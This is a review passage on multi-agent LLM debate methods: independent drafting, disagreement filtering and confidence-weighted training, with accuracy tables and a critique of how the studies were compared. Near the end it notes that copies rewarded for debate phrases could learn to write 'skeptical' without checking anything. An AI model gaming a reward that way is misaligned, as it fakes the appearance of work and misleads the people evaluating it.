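Some remedies start before any agent can influence another. *Voting or Consensus?* tested two of them with three copies of Llama 3 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Normally the copies spoke in turn. In All-Agents Drafting, every copy wrote a solution alone before the usual discussion. In Collective Improvement, the copies also drafted alone, but afterwards they saw only one another's latest solutions and couldn't discuss them.

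The researchers also tried telling copies to be critical, and having them share their reasoning without a final answer:

| Procedure | Similarity of final answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in turn | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| All-Agents Drafting | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Collective Improvement | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Critical tone | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Reasoning without answers | 0.916 | 51.9% |

The paper reports a 3.3-point gain from drafting, although these averages imply 4.5. Either way, limiting communication helped more. The critical tone made the answers just as dissimilar but added only about a point, so dissimilar wording can't explain why Collective Improvement worked. More likely, it worked because the copies had solved the problem separately before they compared results.

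Longer discussion slightly reduced accuracy and seems to make agents less likely to object. When asked whether to challenge the group's final answer, copies that could read the discussion did so less often than copies that saw only the answer. On the yes-or-no questions, challenges fell by 60%.

The comparison does not include a vote among the same number of independent answers. Collective Improvement moves the debate closer to such a vote, so some of its gain may come from undoing harm that speaking in turn caused.

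### Passing on the messages that disagree

Diversity-Aware Retention, the method in *Hear Both Sides*, lets agents answer freely but filters what they read. After each round, a separate language model reads every response and the majority answer, then selects by number the responses that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The agents receive those responses word for word, along with the majority answer and a score for each agent's uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answer.

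In the opening example, the two copies that answered 117 would read only the response that gave 124, since the other 117 response adds nothing new. The copy that answered 124 would read all the responses. With the filter, the group reached 124.

The researchers tested four small models, with four copies in each group, on arithmetic, school maths, chatbot responses, formal logic, medicine and common sense:

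| Model | Vote on first answers | Ordinary debate | Diversity-Aware Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The average lead over voting was three points, but the comparison gave debate an advantage. The vote used four answers, while a two-round debate generates twelve. The researchers also reported whichever of the two rounds scored better, which a user couldn't do without knowing the correct answers.

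Most of the gain also probably came from something other than the disagreement itself. On arithmetic and formal logic with the two Qwen models, ordinary debate averaged 45.6% and the full method 58.5%. When the filter kept the most similar responses instead of the disagreeing ones, the average was still 54.8%, which is about 70% of the improvement. Shorter prompts or the extra information about votes and uncertainty may explain much of that. The filter also removed few responses. With four copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it passed on about 3.7 of the four on average.

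The filter is risky because it would have shown the two correct copies only the wrong answer if 117 had been right. Whether this does damage depends on how well the copies can check that answer, and small models are rather bad at checking.

### Stating and weighing confidence

Agents could instead read everything but give more weight to peers who are likely to be right. Besides the varied start, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proposes training copies to end each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to use the scores they receive.

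Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to report its confidence accurately. If w is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is proportional to

z · log w + (1 − z) · log(1 − w)

A copy that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by reporting a confidence of 0.7. Reporting 0.9 would raise its reward a little when it is right but lower its reward much more when it is wrong. In the second stage, the copy reads its peers' reasoning, answers and confidence, and revises. It gets a reward both for a correct answer and for accurate confidence.

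Zhu and colleagues prove that weighting peers' answers by confidence can break the martingale. For each peer that chose an option, an agent adds that peer's confidence to the option's weight instead of adding 1. In the earlier example, five agents start at (3, 2), each with a 60% belief in the right answer. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, the expected belief after one round is 64%. It would fall if wrong answers came with more confidence than right ones, which is a danger when copies share a misconception.

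Averaged over eight tests, the scores were:

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Vote on first answers | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Varied start | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Varied start, trained without confidence | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Varied start, trained confidence | 75.1% | 70.6% |

The copies trained without confidence are the most useful control. They learned to pick the best answer from a debate, with no reward for accurate confidence, and scored one to two points lower than the copies that had that reward. Debate with trained confidence also beat voting by 1.5 to 6 points on the two tests that the training had not covered, graduate science and school science, so the gain did not come only from practice on similar questions. Still, the debate again generated far more answers than the vote, and the paper doesn't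 report a vote among the trained copies.

Showing agents uncertainty scores does little by itself. *Hear Both Sides* added them to ordinary debate without any training, and average accuracy across its four models rose by only 0.1 points.

As a side effect, training also led some copies to stop responding to their peers and write only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues countered this by rewarding words and phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". The reward makes a response look like part of a debate, but a copy could easily learn to write "skeptical" without checking anything.

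### When an agent should change its answer

Agents that never listen to each other keep all their variety, but their debate then amounts to a vote that takes more computation. Hao and colleagues made agents resist their peers regardless of who was right. This prevented both harmful and helpful switches, and accuracy didn't detectably improve. Qian's agents rarely changed their positions on opinion questions, but firmness alone isn't a sign of good reasoning. Zollman's doctors benefited from transient diversity because it kept them testing the new drug.

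An agent should update on evidence it can check. In the arithmetic example, a copy that answered 117 should compare the two solutions line by line, find where they differ and redo that step. If its line is wrong, it should switch even if every other copy answered 117. If it finds no mistake, a second copy answering 117 should add little to its confidence. A new document or test result can also justify a change, as can an accurate confidence score when nothing else is available.

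Researchers usually judge updates by counting changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, but these counts can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 agents start out right and 20 wrong, and every agent has a 10% chance of switching to the other answer. On average, eight agents will switch from right to wrong and only two from wrong to right, even though the agents have no preference for wrong answers. Wynn and colleagues found more harmful switches than helpful ones, and part of that difference could come from groups that started with more right answers than wrong ones.

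Hao and colleagues therefore compared rates among agents that had a chance to make each kind of change: wrong agents with at least one right peer, and right agents. They adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer and 24% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. When agents also saw their peers' reasoning, the rates were 40% and 32%. So these copies switched to right answers more readily than to wrong ones, but reading arguments hardly changed the gap.

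Of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer to learn from. Even one right peer usually wasn't enough. When the researchers constructed the peers' answers, accuracy was 6% with no right peer among four, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. A lone copy with the right answer will therefore usually lose to the majority.

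Other studies try to find out why an agent changed its answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) makes agents answer after reading their peers but before writing any reasoning, and separates each message into its answer and its argument. This should help identify explanations that an agent makes up after switching. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, another model rates each argument from 1 to 4, and the researchers check whether agents follow the highly rated ones. The rating model can be wrong, but this comes closer to measuring persuasion than counting how many agents end up agreeing.
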